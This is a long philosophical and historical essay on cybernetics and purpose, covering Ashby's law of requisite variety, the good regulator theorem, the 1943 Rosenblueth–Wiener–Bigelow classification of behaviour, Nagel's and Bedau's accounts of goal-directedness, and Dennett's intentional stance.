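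Ashby called the number of distinguishable states in a set its variety, and he usually took the logarithm of that number, which turns the division into a subtraction:

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

Here V_O, V_D and V_R are the varieties of the outcomes, the disturbances and the responses. With nine disturbances and three responses, V_D is about 3.17 bits and V_R about 1.58, so V_O is at least about 1.58 bits, which again means three outcomes. This limit is the law of requisite variety. Once the variety of outcomes is at this minimum, only a greater variety of responses can reduce it further.

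The law assumes that no outcome repeats within a column, so that if R never changed its response, every disturbance would produce a different outcome. Another of Ashby's tables, with five disturbances and four responses, breaks this condition. The formula gives a minimum of two outcomes (5/4, rounded up), but R can get outcome a every time because every row contains it. In one column, a appears in four of the five rows, so a single response produces a for four of the disturbances. A tortoise's shell works similarly, reducing all sorts of blows and bites to a negligible disturbance of the tissues inside. Ashby allowed for such cases by letting each outcome occur k times in a column, which weakens the law to V_O ≥ V_D − log k − V_R.

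Many people who cite the law leave out this correction. Heylighen and Joslyn point out in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, that the popular version of the law does not hold in general. In that version, a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only raise or lower its rate of random movement, yet finds food and escapes poisons in quite a complex environment.

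Having plenty of responses is not enough either, because they have to match the disturbances. Ashby's second proof, which uses Claude Shannon's information theory, brings this out. Let H(D), H(R) and H(E) be the average uncertainty about the disturbance, the response and the outcome, and let H_D(R) be the uncertainty about the response that remains for someone who knows the disturbance. Under a condition that corresponds to the one about columns:

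H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H_D(R)]

The bracket is the amount of information that the responses carry about the disturbances. If a regulator picks among a thousand responses at random, H(R) is large but H_D(R) is just as large, so the bracket is zero and the lower bound on the outcomes does not change. This is close to a mathematical statement of the 1961 postulate.

One of the book's exercises concerns a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, in a code that carries two bits a letter. He therefore receives 576,000 bits a day, while the enemy's variety is ten million bits a day, so he cannot completely control the battle, however clever he is.

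Ashby stressed that no new device or discovery could overturn the law, because it is a fact about how outcomes can be arranged in a table. But experiments must settle whether a real organism's table meets the condition about columns, and it does not when the organism is protected by a shell, blubber or a thick skull.

### The intelligence amplifier

Ashby concluded from the law that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly said to be total, amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". But a dictator's subordinates make selections of their own, and in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) Ashby explained how one person's small selection can set off a much larger one.

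Ashby's model was the stoker in a factory, who could never turn the wheels himself but could release enough energy to turn them by shovelling coal. Selection can also work in two stages. Suppose Ashby needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green takes one bit. His secretary then selects Green too, but from the 50,000 numbers in the directory, which takes 15.6 bits.

Generating possible answers is easier than selecting a right one. Ashby calculated that if someone read the left and right turns of colliding air molecules as a code, the molecules in one cubic centimetre would produce a given 13-symbol equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. They would also produce all the wrong versions, so a problem-solver needs something that stops at a right one.

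In Ashby's design, a person first states the goal. His example was an economy with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. An engineer then connects the economy to a machine that can come to rest only when those conditions hold. Until then, the machine keeps making random changes to the economy. The combined system can stay in a state only if both parts can, so the economy cannot settle in any state that fails the conditions. The homeostat worked on the same principle, with centred magnets as the goal.

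The machine may select far more than its designer could without violating the postulate, because every trial brings in information about the economy that the designer never had. But the trials cannot give the machine a better goal. A government could meet all three conditions by conscripting everyone without a job, and the machine would settle on that policy as readily as on any other that met them.

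A search might also take too long. Ashby estimated that looking two moves ahead for each side in a chess position with ten pieces a side means searching about 6⁴⁰ possibilities, which would take nearly a billion billion years at a million a second. He listed several ways to shorten a search, such as solving parts of the problem separately, using lessons from earlier problems, and searching in a model instead of the real thing. For example, Leverrier and Adams found Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper, when a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime.

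Each yes-or-no question can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so finding one answer in a million takes about 20 questions. A machine that can only try the answers one by one will need about half a million trials on average, and running those trials on a real economy would be intolerable for the people living in it. Ashby claimed only that the possibility was still open.

### Must a good regulator be a model?

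In 1956 Ashby treated searching in a model as one option among several. Ashby and Roger Conant, an information engineer at the University of Illinois, later argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) that making a model was compulsory. They hoped to found a "theoretical neurology" on the result, since a brain that regulates well would have to model its surroundings.

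Conant and Ashby proved a narrower result than their title states. Let S be the state of the system that needs regulating and R the regulator's response, and suppose that S and R together determine the outcome Z. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of Z, the average uncertainty about the outcome, as small as possible. Suppose a regulator sometimes gives different responses to the same state, and these lead to different outcomes. Using the response that leads to the more common outcome slightly more often would lower the entropy, so the regulator is not optimal. All the responses that an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. A designer can keep one of them and drop the rest without raising the entropy, which leaves a regulator whose response is a function of the state, R = h(S). Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system.

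They acknowledged that regulators without this form can be just as successful, though "unnecessarily complex". The function h can also discard nearly all information about the system. If one response works best in every state, h assigns that response to every state, so a lever jammed in the corresponding position counts as a "model" of the system it regulates.

John Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) discusses the mathematician John Baez's doubts about whether the original paper proves what it sets out to prove. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* quotes a blunter remark by Wentworth, that the paper has perhaps "the most misleading title and summary" he had seen on a mathematics paper. He wrote that the paper's claim is false if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about them. He is right that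 the title is misleading, but the theorem itself is sound.

Conant and Ashby also treated the kind of regulator Ashby had started from as inferior. A thermostat reacts only after the temperature has moved away from its target, so some variation always remains. A cow can do better because nerves in its skin respond to cold before its blood has cooled. If someone blows ice-cold air past it, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first.

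Later researchers have tried to get closer to the title's claim. Francis and Wonham published control theory's internal model principle in 1976, but it often needs strong assumptions. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a theorem that covers every good regulator, but they changed what counts as a model to do so. Each internal state of their agent determines an action, and a sensor reading then moves the agent to its next state. An observer specifies which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty set of good combinations is closed, meaning that agent and environment never leave it once they are in it.

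The observer can use this closed set to attribute beliefs to the agent. Suppose a thermostat's closed set pairs "heater on" only with room temperatures from 19°C to 22°C, and "heater off" only with 22°C to 25°C. The observer can then treat "on" as the belief that the room is between 19°C and 22°C. Because the set is closed, the beliefs change with each sensor reading in a way that a careful reasoner could defend, and they always imply that the goal is met. The converse of the theorem also holds, so an agent that can be interpreted this way, with its real environment as the model, is a good regulator.

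Even a doorstop meets the theorem's conditions. It has only one state, so an observer can attribute only one, unchanging belief to it. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial interpretation and contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change as clues come in. Most systems of interest lie somewhere between the two, and the theorem does not measure where. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers begin by building a model. They also hold that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, because the observer chooses the boundary and the goal.

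A system needs a model more when its goal can vary, because a jammed lever may serve one goal but will not serve many. Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals, in an environment it can fully observe, must encode a predictive model of that environment in its behaviour.

### Selection in every machine

The amplifier needs a person to state its goal, but Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, argued that selection goes on in every machine anyway. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* reproduces the core of the argument. Systems in general go to equilibrium, and most of a system's states are not equilibria, so a system going to equilibrium passes from a larger number of states to a smaller number. Ashby regarded this as selection in a purely objective sense, because the system rejects the states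 it leaves and retains the one it stays in.

Ashby concluded that every isolated, determinate system with unchanging laws will develop organisms adapted to their environments. His argument relies on the same veto as the amplifier. If one part of the system is called the organism and the rest its environment, the whole can rest only in a state where each part can rest under the conditions the other provides. A form that its surroundings would destroy therefore cannot last. Rest can include movement within limits, so a mouse that keeps running from a cat and stays alive would count as being at rest.

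The premise is not true of every such system. A frictionless pendulum is isolated and determinate and has unchanging laws, but it swings forever. Selection requires different starting states to end up in the same later state, which never happens under reversible laws, such as those of classical mechanics. A real pendulum comes to rest because it loses energy to the air and its bearings, so it isn't isolated. The argument works better for systems that an observer describes by a few large-scale variables, ignoring where the lost energy goes.

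Even then, "organism" and "adapted" mean very little, since by this standard a boulder at the bottom of a valley is adapted to the valley. Ashby knew that most equilibria are dull. In the 1961 talk he remarked that a dish of sand has a great many, but that its grains hardly move before they reach one, and he urged people to study systems that follow long and complicated paths before settling. But nothing in the 1962 argument guarantees that such systems will arise. The homeostat is not much help either, because Goldstein, in his introduction to *Principles of the self-organizing system*, attributes its reorganisation to the random settings at its upper level, not to any innate tendency to change.

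Suppose that a marble can start at any of 1,024 distinguishable places in a bowl and always ends at the bottom. It has made a ten-bit selection, whereas the man in Ashby's example who chooses between two plumbers makes a one-bit selection. A scale of intelligence that ranks the marble above the man is hard to take seriously. Ashby would not have objected to the marble merely scoring above zero, and a scale can measure something real even at very small values, as mass does for a speck of dust.

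Ashby's earlier work suggests a way to avoid this problem. The 1961 definition requires selection to be appropriate, which presupposes a goal, and to be based on information received. The bowl, like the tortoise's shell, works without changing its response, and it brings the marble to the same place from every starting point. Its contribution therefore belongs under log k. If we count only the reduction due to information about disturbances, the marble scores zero, a thermostat scores a little and a chess player scores a great deal. The word "intelligent" then still has a use, and the 1962 argument is about something else.

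But the score depends on where an observer draws the line between the regulator and its surroundings. The force on the marble varies with its position, so an observer who counts that force as a response will find that it carries plenty of information about the marble's displacement. This is a version of the equilibrium problem, the objection that pendulums and marbles pass tests meant for things with goals. Ashby thought such lines were partly a matter of convenience, so he had little basis for insisting on one of them.

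Ashby's definition also fails to distinguish preprogrammed answers from understanding. A candidate who has memorised a stolen answer sheet selects every right answer because of information received. Under the definition, this candidate scores the same as one who understands the subject. Ashby could fairly reply that an examiner has only to change the questions, but then a score for intelligence applies only to a particular range of problems.

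Klaus Krippendorff, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence*, objects that choosing well is only half of intelligence. The other half is drawing the distinctions that create the options. He thinks Ashby largely neglected this half, and that it is also missing from tests that give a fixed list of alternatives. In Ashby's games, someone has drawn up the rows and columns before play begins. With the amplifier, a person has already chosen unemployment, violent crime and family income as the criteria, and the machine cannot add a fourth criterion.

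## The view that purpose is a pattern in behaviour

Ashby was willing to call any stable system goal-seeking, even a pendulum. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wanted a narrower class that still included both machines and animals. They and the philosophers who refined their view held that purpose is a pattern in what a thing does. An investigator can find this pattern by watching the thing and interfering with it, without knowing what the thing is made of or whether it thinks.

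Suppose an investigator suspects that a torpedo's goal is to reach a particular ship. She can have the ship turn, launch the torpedo from the other side, or let a current push it off course. If the torpedo changes direction each time and keeps closing on the ship, her guess has passed tests it could have failed. If it carries straight on, she was wrong. The result doesn't depend on what she hoped to find, and she could run the same tests on a shark. Her explanation also doesn't require a cause that comes after its effect, because the torpedo turns in response to sound reaching it now, not to a future collision.

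Rosenblueth and Wiener later gave a more vivid argument in a passage that opens *The Engineering of Purpose*. They imagined a car chasing a man to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if machinery were steering instead of a person. The man would have to dodge the same way in both cases. Anyone who thinks only one of the cars has a purpose must point to something other than the chase. Biologists are in much the same position as the man, because they can't ask a woodpecker what it is looking for and have to work it out from where the bird goes and when it stops.

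### The 1943 classification

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined behaviour broadly, as any change in a thing with respect to its surroundings. They proposed to study it by comparing inputs (outside events that alter the thing) with outputs (changes the thing produces in its surroundings), leaving aside the thing's internal structure. Their argument depends heavily on this choice. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener thought different physical structures could produce the same output from the same input, so a machine and an animal can belong to one class however much they differ inside. For example, the 1943 paper contrasts a television receiver, which scans a picture in sequence at about 20 million signals a second, with a human eye, which has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working side by side.

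The classification consists of four questions, each of which applies only to behaviour that got a "yes" to the question before.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for its output? | Active | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Can someone interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless: a roulette wheel |
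| Do signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is going on? | Feedback, or "teleological": a machine that follows a moving light | No feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
| Does the object act on a forecast of where the goal will be? | Predictive: a cat running to where a mouse is heading | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with some other object or event. They used this definition to reject the view that all machines have purposes. The makers of a roulette wheel design it to favour no result. A clock's designer has a purpose, but the clock's movement leads to no final condition. A person can use a gun for a purpose, but can just as easily fire it at random. Reaching the target is part of how a target-seeking torpedo works, however,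 so Rosenblueth and colleagues called such machines "intrinsically purposeful".

Rosenblueth and colleagues were less clear about whether purpose requires feedback. They counted a snake's strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, because it is so fast that nerve impulses probably have no time to travel from the snake's eyes to its brain and on to its muscles to correct its aim mid-strike. But they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas suggests that a signal from the prey has to start the strike, whereas in teleological behaviour such signals keep steering the movement until it ends. This explanation fits the snake but not another of Rosenblueth and colleagues' examples, a machine set to hit a luminous object although it can't detect light.

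The best evidence that the classification was useful came from medicine. A machine that follows a moving light can overshoot, turn back too hard and overshoot further on the other side, until it misses altogether. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, have a similar problem. They look normal at rest, but when they lift a glass of water to their mouths, the hand swings more and more widely and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum mainly controls feedback in purposeful movement. They had used a known fault in machines to form a hypothesis about the brain that physiologists could test. The comparison supports the claim that people and machines share a mechanism, but someone could accept that claim and still deny that machines have purposes.

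Rosenblueth and colleagues used prediction to distinguish simple animals from complex ones. A cat chasing a mouse only has to forecast the mouse's path, but a person throwing a stone at a moving target also has to forecast the stone's path. A bloodhound following a trail makes no forecast, since a scent carries information about place but not time. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that humans may differ from other mammals in how many such forecasts they can combine. The difference between a person and a torpedo would then be one of degree, and they wrote that no difference in kind between machines and organisms had appeared so far.

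Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, which seems to make purpose depend on an interpreter. But on the next page they called the torpedo intrinsically purposeful. They conceded that the definition was vague and "operationally largely meaningless", but they kept the concept because people plainly have purposes. Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects the purpose, they argued, and the muscles then contract without further instruction. An experimenter who stimulates the brain's motor regions with a current produces a movement but not a voluntary act. They therefore regarded human purpose as a physiological fact. A torpedo performs no voluntary acts, so their claim about it probably has to rest on feedback. Engineers can check whether the remaining error controls the rudder, regardless of how anyone interprets the torpedo.

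### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked nearly every step of this argument. *Philosophy of Science* printed his objections, a reply and his rejoinder in its October 1950 issue. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) pointed out that under the 1943 definition, a motionless object "behaves" if things move around it. He also noted that Rosenblueth and colleagues had used "correlation" once, without defining it. He took it in its ordinary sense, in which any two things that stand in some mutual relation are correlated.

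The definition of a goal as a final condition with a definite relation in time to another event is far too broad. Suppose that a clock's spring runs down and its hands stop just as the last guest leaves a party. By this definition the clock appears to have a purpose, although it was supposed to be an example of a machine without one. The obvious repair is to require that the clock would also have stopped at the guest's departure if the guest had left earlier or later. Later versions of the view all include a similar requirement.

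Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, replied that there seemed to be little in their 1943 paper to which Taylor did not object. According to Nahas, they also revised their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. But a needle knocked aside returns using the energy of the knock, as a pendulum does. The 1943 classification had excluded pendulums because of their energy source, before goals were considered, and the revised one no longer did. Rosenblueth and Wiener also argued that a machine's goal can differ from its designer's, since a weapon might persistently hunt targets that nobody meant it to hit.

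Taylor granted in his rejoinder that they had cleared up some difficulties. They had rebuked him for not saying what he took purpose to be. He accepted the rebuke but did not agree that the omission weakened his criticisms. He now gave an account of purpose that relied on belief and desire. He used "belief" broadly enough that someone whose chair collapses counts as having believed it would hold, even if they had never thought about it. He also cited a 1917 paper by the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry that contained virtually the same thesis as theirs and included the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among its examples. Nahas notes that Wiener had attended Perry's seminars.

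Taylor's most serious objection was that it is hard to identify the goal of a machine's behaviour without tacitly introducing human purposes. After a torpedo hits a ship, for example, the wreckage sinks to the seabed. Why is the goal the collision rather than the arrival at the seabed? Rosenblueth and Wiener could reasonably reply that the torpedo corrects its course when something threatens the collision but does nothing to make sure it reaches the seabed. This reply relies on what the torpedo would do in other circumstances as well as what it did, so the 1943 definition needed more detail.

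### Directive correlation, plasticity and persistence

Gerd Sommerhoff supplied some of that detail in *Analytical Biology*, which also appeared in 1950. His term "directive correlation" has an exact meaning, unlike the "correlation" that Taylor complained about. Take an anti-aircraft gun as an example. The aircraft's course at one moment, c, affects both the aircraft's position when the shell arrives, E(c), and, through the radar and the aiming gear, the gun's aim, R(c). The aim is directively correlated with the position if R(c) and E(c) together produce a hit for every c within some range, while an aim that belongs to a different course would miss. A gun that hits one aircraft by luck doesn't qualify, because it would have missed if the aircraft had flown differently.

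Other philosophers put the same idea in terms of plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic if it can reach the same end by different routes or from different starting points. Richard Braithwaite, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, also included reaching the same end in different surroundings. Behaviour is persistent if the system corrects its course when something pushes it off. Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, developed the best-known version in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and returned to it in 1977.

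Nagel's main example was the concentration of water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. In his simplified account, the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. If the animal drinks and three more units of water enter its blood each minute, the kidneys can remove three more units, or remove two more while the muscles release one fewer. If the animal sweats, both rates change the other way. The body's behaviour is plastic because it can reach the same concentration from above or below and by different combinations of the two rates. It is also persistent, because a second drink produces a second correction.

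Nagel's formal definition starts with the parts of a system that affect whether it is in its goal state. A change in one part is a "primary variation" if it would take the system out of that state unless some other part changed too. The system is goal-directed if the other parts then change to keep it in the goal state or bring it back. Nagel accepted that goal-directedness was a matter of degree, since some systems can compensate for a wider range of primary variations than others.

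He also required, following Sommerhoff, that the variables be independent. Within limits, any value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible with any values of the others at that moment. The Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that reduce the steam supply as an engine speeds up, illustrates this requirement. If a mechanic disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms spread at any angle, because the two are related only through the connection someone built and not by a law of nature. A pendulum fails the requirement because, for a given mass and length, its displacement at any moment fixes the force that pulls the bob back.

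### The equilibrium problem

Nagel needed the extra requirement to exclude systems that only settle into equilibrium. A marble in a bowl is plastic, because it reaches the bottom from any side, and persistent, because it rolls back after every push, but hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. Nagel admitted that without some further condition, "goal-directed" would apply to nearly every process and so be superfluous.

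In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tested Nagel's requirement and several possible repairs to it on a series of increasingly odd pendulums. Nagel had not made clear which variables must be independent, so Bedau began with the plainest reading, that at least two independent variables must govern the system. A simple pendulum fails this test, as it should. But a pendulum whose bob hangs from a rubber band that changes length with the local temperature passes, because temperature and gravity both govern the swing and nobody can derive the temperature from gravity. So does a pendulum that hangs beneath a balloon, where gravity varies slightly as changes in air pressure make the balloon rise and fall. Unpredictable weather surely can't give a pendulum a goal. Most real pendulums pass too, since their air resistance or string length varies independently of gravity.

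But changes in temperature or air pressure don't bring the bob back to the centre. A defender could therefore require at least two independent restoring forces, by analogy with the kidneys and muscles, which both correct the water in the blood. This excludes the rubber and balloon pendulums. Bedau's counterexample is a steel bob that swings above a magnet, so that gravity and magnetism both pull it back. If the defender also requires the restoring forces to be coordinated, the magnetic pendulum is excluded, but so is the regulation of water, because the kidneys and muscles each respond to the concentration of water in the blood and not to each other. If responding to a common cause counts as coordination, then gravity and magnetism are coordinated too, since both forces on the bob depend on its displacement.

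Another possible requirement is that the forces that deflect the system be independent of those that restore it. This excludes every pendulum in the series, because each bob's displacement determines how strongly it is pulled back. But it also excludes nearly all the systems that the definition should include. An animal's healthy kidneys remove more water because there is more water to remove, and this dependence makes the system persistent. If the corrections were independent of the disturbances, they would succeed only by luck.

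Nagel's later account allowed a disturbance and its correction to depend on each other if the system itself brings the dependence about, as an engine does when someone has connected its governor. Bedau replied that a marble in a bowl meets this condition too. If someone shatters the bowl, a push on the marble no longer produces a force towards the centre, so the marble's return also depended on how the system was put together. Cutting a pendulum's string has the same effect. Bedau seems right, because the laws of physics connect displacement with a restoring force only when there is a bowl, just as they connect a surplus of water with its removal only when there is a kidney.

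Finally, someone could object that the causal connection in a marble or a pendulum is too simple and direct. Bedau answered with a contraption in which a pendulum hangs on a rubber band above an electromagnet and is joined to a second pendulum inside a gravity-free chamber. A distant waterfall powers the electromagnet, and traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the temperature of the band. These connections are complex and indirect, but the contraption has no more of a goal than the simple pendulum did. Bedau concluded that no amount of added complexity makes a pendulum goal-directed, and proposed that goal-directed behaviour must be of value to something.

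### Energy, degrees and surrounding structures

Bedau's series omits the first condition in the 1943 classification, that the object must supply the energy for its own output. Powers (1995), a control theorist, showed why this condition might matter. Someone who lifts a ten-gram marble two centimetres up the side of a bowl does about two millijoules of work, and the marble has only that energy to return with. A control system such as a thermostat has its own energy supply, so a very small disturbance can set off a large response, which Powers called amplification. This allows the system to start opposing a disturbance before the disturbance has done much work on it. Powers traced the origin of purpose to this unequal relationship between a system and its surroundings.

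This condition deals with the pendulums better than any of Nagel's. The simple, rubber, balloon and magnetic pendulums all fail it, because whatever moves the bob aside also supplies the energy for its return. Even the electromagnet above doesn't help if its current stays the same wherever the bob is. To pass, the pendulum would need a sensor that increased the current as the bob moved away from the centre. It would then be the same kind of regulator as a thermostat, and it would no longer be obvious that it has no goal. The condition also fits the behavioural view, because an investigator can check it from outside by comparing the energy of the disturbance with that of the response.

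But the behavioural view sorts some cases badly. The 1943 paper uses a soaring bird as an example of passive behaviour, since the energy of the rising air remains external to the bird. By the paper's classification, a vulture that soars towards a carcass therefore has no purpose in doing so. Powers can count the vulture as purposeful, because it uses small muscle movements to direct much larger forces. He has more trouble with the Sun, which hardly anyone would say has a goal. If its core contracts slightly, it heats up, fusion speeds up steeply, and the extra energy makes the core expand and cool again. The Sun therefore amplifies small changes and opposes them, using its own energy supply. Powers wrote that such processes are generally absent from the inanimate world, but the Sun is an exception. He could exclude it by also requiring a sensor and a stored reference value, as he did when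 he described an enzyme system as a control system. But whether a system has a sensor is a question about its parts, and the behavioural view was supposed to avoid such questions.

The simplest reply is to accept that the marble is goal-directed, but only slightly. Rosenblueth and Wiener were willing to say something similar about the compass needle, and Nagel's own definition allows for degrees. A marble returns only if it is still inside the bowl, whereas a woodpecker that finds no grubs in one tree can try another, and it can get past a far greater variety of obstacles. If goal-directedness comes in degrees, it can apply to nearly everything and still be useful, just as it is useful to know which things are hot even though everything has a temperature. This answers Nagel's worry that a concept that applied so widely would be useless.

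Anyone who treats purpose as a matter of degree has to say what makes the degree higher. A marble in a bowl the size of a stadium can start from many more places than a marble in a teacup, but it does not seem any closer to having a purpose. Counting kinds of disturbance would work better than counting starting points, though the answer would then depend on how an investigator divides disturbances into kinds. Bedau thinks the attempt is misguided because a woodpecker and a pendulum differ in kind rather than in degree.

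Bedau also raises the problem of faulty systems. If a disease makes an animal's body return the water in its blood to 95 per cent after every disturbance, the behavioural test gives 95 per cent as the body's goal. Most people would say that the goal is still 90 per cent and that the body is failing to reach it. The example of the misdirected weapon suggests that Rosenblueth and Wiener would have accepted the test's result, at least for a machine, but it is harder to accept for an animal that is dying of the disease.

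Dan McShea, a biologist, and Gunnar Babcock, a philosopher, locate the direction outside the system. On McShea's account, something goal-directed moves within a larger structure that guides it in a general way without fixing each step. A bacterium swims inside a cloud of food molecules that is densest near the source, and a torpedo travels through the sound that spreads out from a ship. The bacterium can wander off course and find its way back because the cloud is there too. The account gives plasticity and persistence a common explanation, which Nagel's definition did not attempt to provide. McShea also applies the account to thermostats, embryos and evolution.

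On this account, McShea and Babcock still have to treat the marble as a weak case of goal-directedness, since the bowl is a larger structure that guides it. The account is also less clear when the goal is far away or in the future. Someone who saves for twenty years to buy a house is not moving through a field that the house gives off. McShea answers that a person's wants can act as a larger structure that guides thoughts and actions. The wants may be larger than any single thought, but they are inside the person, so the account begins to resemble the view that purpose needs an inner state.

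### Goals that do not exist

Taylor raised the problem of missing goals in 1950, and the philosopher Israel Scheffler developed it at the end of the decade. A cat crouching at an empty mousehole is waiting for a mouse, but there is no mouse for it to reach by different routes, and none to send the signals that Rosenblueth and colleagues thought purposeful behaviour requires. People also pursue missing goals, as when chemists search for an element that turns out not to exist. In these cases the purpose seems as real as in a successful hunt, but the pattern that is supposed to constitute it never occurs.

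For machines, a defender can redescribe the goal. If a torpedo follows a noisy decoy, the defender can say that its goal was always the loudest source of noise, not the ship. This fits everything the torpedo does, and Rosenblueth and Wiener had already allowed that a machine's goal may not be what its designer intended. Redescribing the goal is harder to defend for the cat. If its goal were to be near holes that smell of mice, a cat that starved after spending its life at empty holes would have achieved its goal perfectly, and it would be odd to call that cat a success.

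A more promising reply relies on what would have happened. Although there is no mouse, the cat would have pounced if one had come out. Similarly, in Scheffler's other example, a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door, and it would have left if the door had opened. The philosopher Lowell Nissen objected that such conditionals can be false even when the goal is real. If it were freezing outside, the dog might feel the cold when the door opened and stay where it was, though it had been trying to get out. Adding "provided that its goal did not change" makes the conditional true but uses the word "goal" in a definition of goals. Adding "in ideal conditions" is not much better, because nobody can say which conditions are ideal without knowing what the dog was trying to do.

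There are also too many true conditionals. The waiting cat would pounce on a mouse, but it would also drink cream if someone put down a saucer, and it would run if a dog appeared. All of these conditionals are true while the cat crouches there, so they can't by themselves make it true that the cat is waiting for a mouse and not for cream. The defender could point out that crouching at a hole is a good way to catch a mouse and a poor way to get cream. This helps with cats because people have seen many cats catch mice, but it helps less with behaviour that has never succeeded, such as a baby's first cry, which could be for milk or for company.

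Something must also make the conditionals true. In a torpedo it is the wiring, which an engineer can describe without mentioning goals, so this part of the argument is not a serious problem for the behavioural view of machines. In the cat it is presumably the state of its brain, which is compatible with believing, as Ashby did, that the brain is a mechanism. But a defender who appeals to the brain to settle whether the cat is waiting for a mouse or for cream is no longer relying only on the pattern in its behaviour. Some later supporters of the feedback theory, including the philosopher Fred Adams, accepted this and required the system to contain a representation of its goal.

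## The view that purpose depends on the observer

It is hard to say what makes it true that a cat crouching at an empty mousehole is waiting for a mouse and not for cream. One answer is that people predict what the cat will do better by assuming that it wants a mouse, and that there is no further fact to find. On this view, a purpose belongs to an observer's description of a system, so examining the system's parts would not reveal it.

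The case for this view starts from physics. Someone who knew the state of every particle in the cat and the room, and could calculate fast enough, could predict each twitch of the cat's ears without using the word "mouse". If purposes exerted some extra influence, the known forces would fail to account for some of the cat's movements, and nobody has found any such movements. A complete list of the physical facts would therefore be enough to predict everything the cat does, even though it contained no purposes. Ashby also assumed that purposes exert no extra influence.

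To predict something, people pick out part of the world as a system, ignore most of its variables and choose a description that makes prediction easy. In Ashby's account, the observer selects the variables, and defenders of the view that purpose depends on the observer add that the observer also supplies the goal. A ship's captain might say that a torpedo is after her ship, while an engineer who designs decoys might say that it is after the loudest noise, and each description suits the speaker's job. The view also explains why people who agree about how every part of a thermostat works can still disagree about whether it has a purpose. On this view, they disagree only about whether the word "purpose" is worth using for it.

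### Three ways to predict a chess computer

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known version of this view in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He considered someone playing chess against a computer who wants to predict its next move. A player taking what Dennett called the physical stance would trace the effects of each input through the circuits until the machine printed a reply. This would work in principle but take far too long. A player taking the design stance would assume that every part does its job and work through the program's instructions. Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict in this way.

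The remaining option was the intentional stance, in which the player assumes that the computer has information about the board and wants to win, works out the best move for it, and expects that move. This prediction can fail even if every component works, because the program may play badly. A design-stance prediction fails if a wire breaks, and only the physical stance can predict the break. The same person can treat the computer as an opponent during the game and as a circuit when repairing it, without contradiction.

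Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system "only in relation to the strategies of someone" who wants to explain and predict it. He thought it pointless to ask whether the computer really had beliefs, since its opponent would calculate the same move after replacing "belief" with "stored information". In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further and argued that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail is a believer in the fullest sense.

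An observer could attribute beliefs and desires to anything, but Dennett's account excludes cases where doing so adds no predictive power. His test case was the lectern in front of him, which an observer could treat as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that it would, and the observer invented the beliefs to fit. The same reasoning excludes the marble in the bowl, which had caused trouble for behavioural definitions of purpose. Saying that the marble wants to reach the bottom adds no predictions to those we can make by saying that it rolls downhill.

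However, the exclusion depends on which other descriptions are available. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one. That is useful advice for a householder who knows no physics and wants to protect a water pump.

Dennett placed the thermostat near the bottom of a scale. An observer could credit it with perhaps half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But an engineer could attach the same mechanism to other devices to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about the mechanism ties its states to heat. Dennett then imagined giving it an eye that could recognise shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other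 jobs the device could do without being rebuilt. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is practical, and at that stage Dennett was willing to say that it has beliefs about the heat in the room. He denied that there is any single point at which real beliefs begin.

People who treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree need a reason to rank a cat above a thermostat, and this gives them one. But the scale measures how specific a system's beliefs are, and it is not obvious that a system with more specific beliefs has more purpose.

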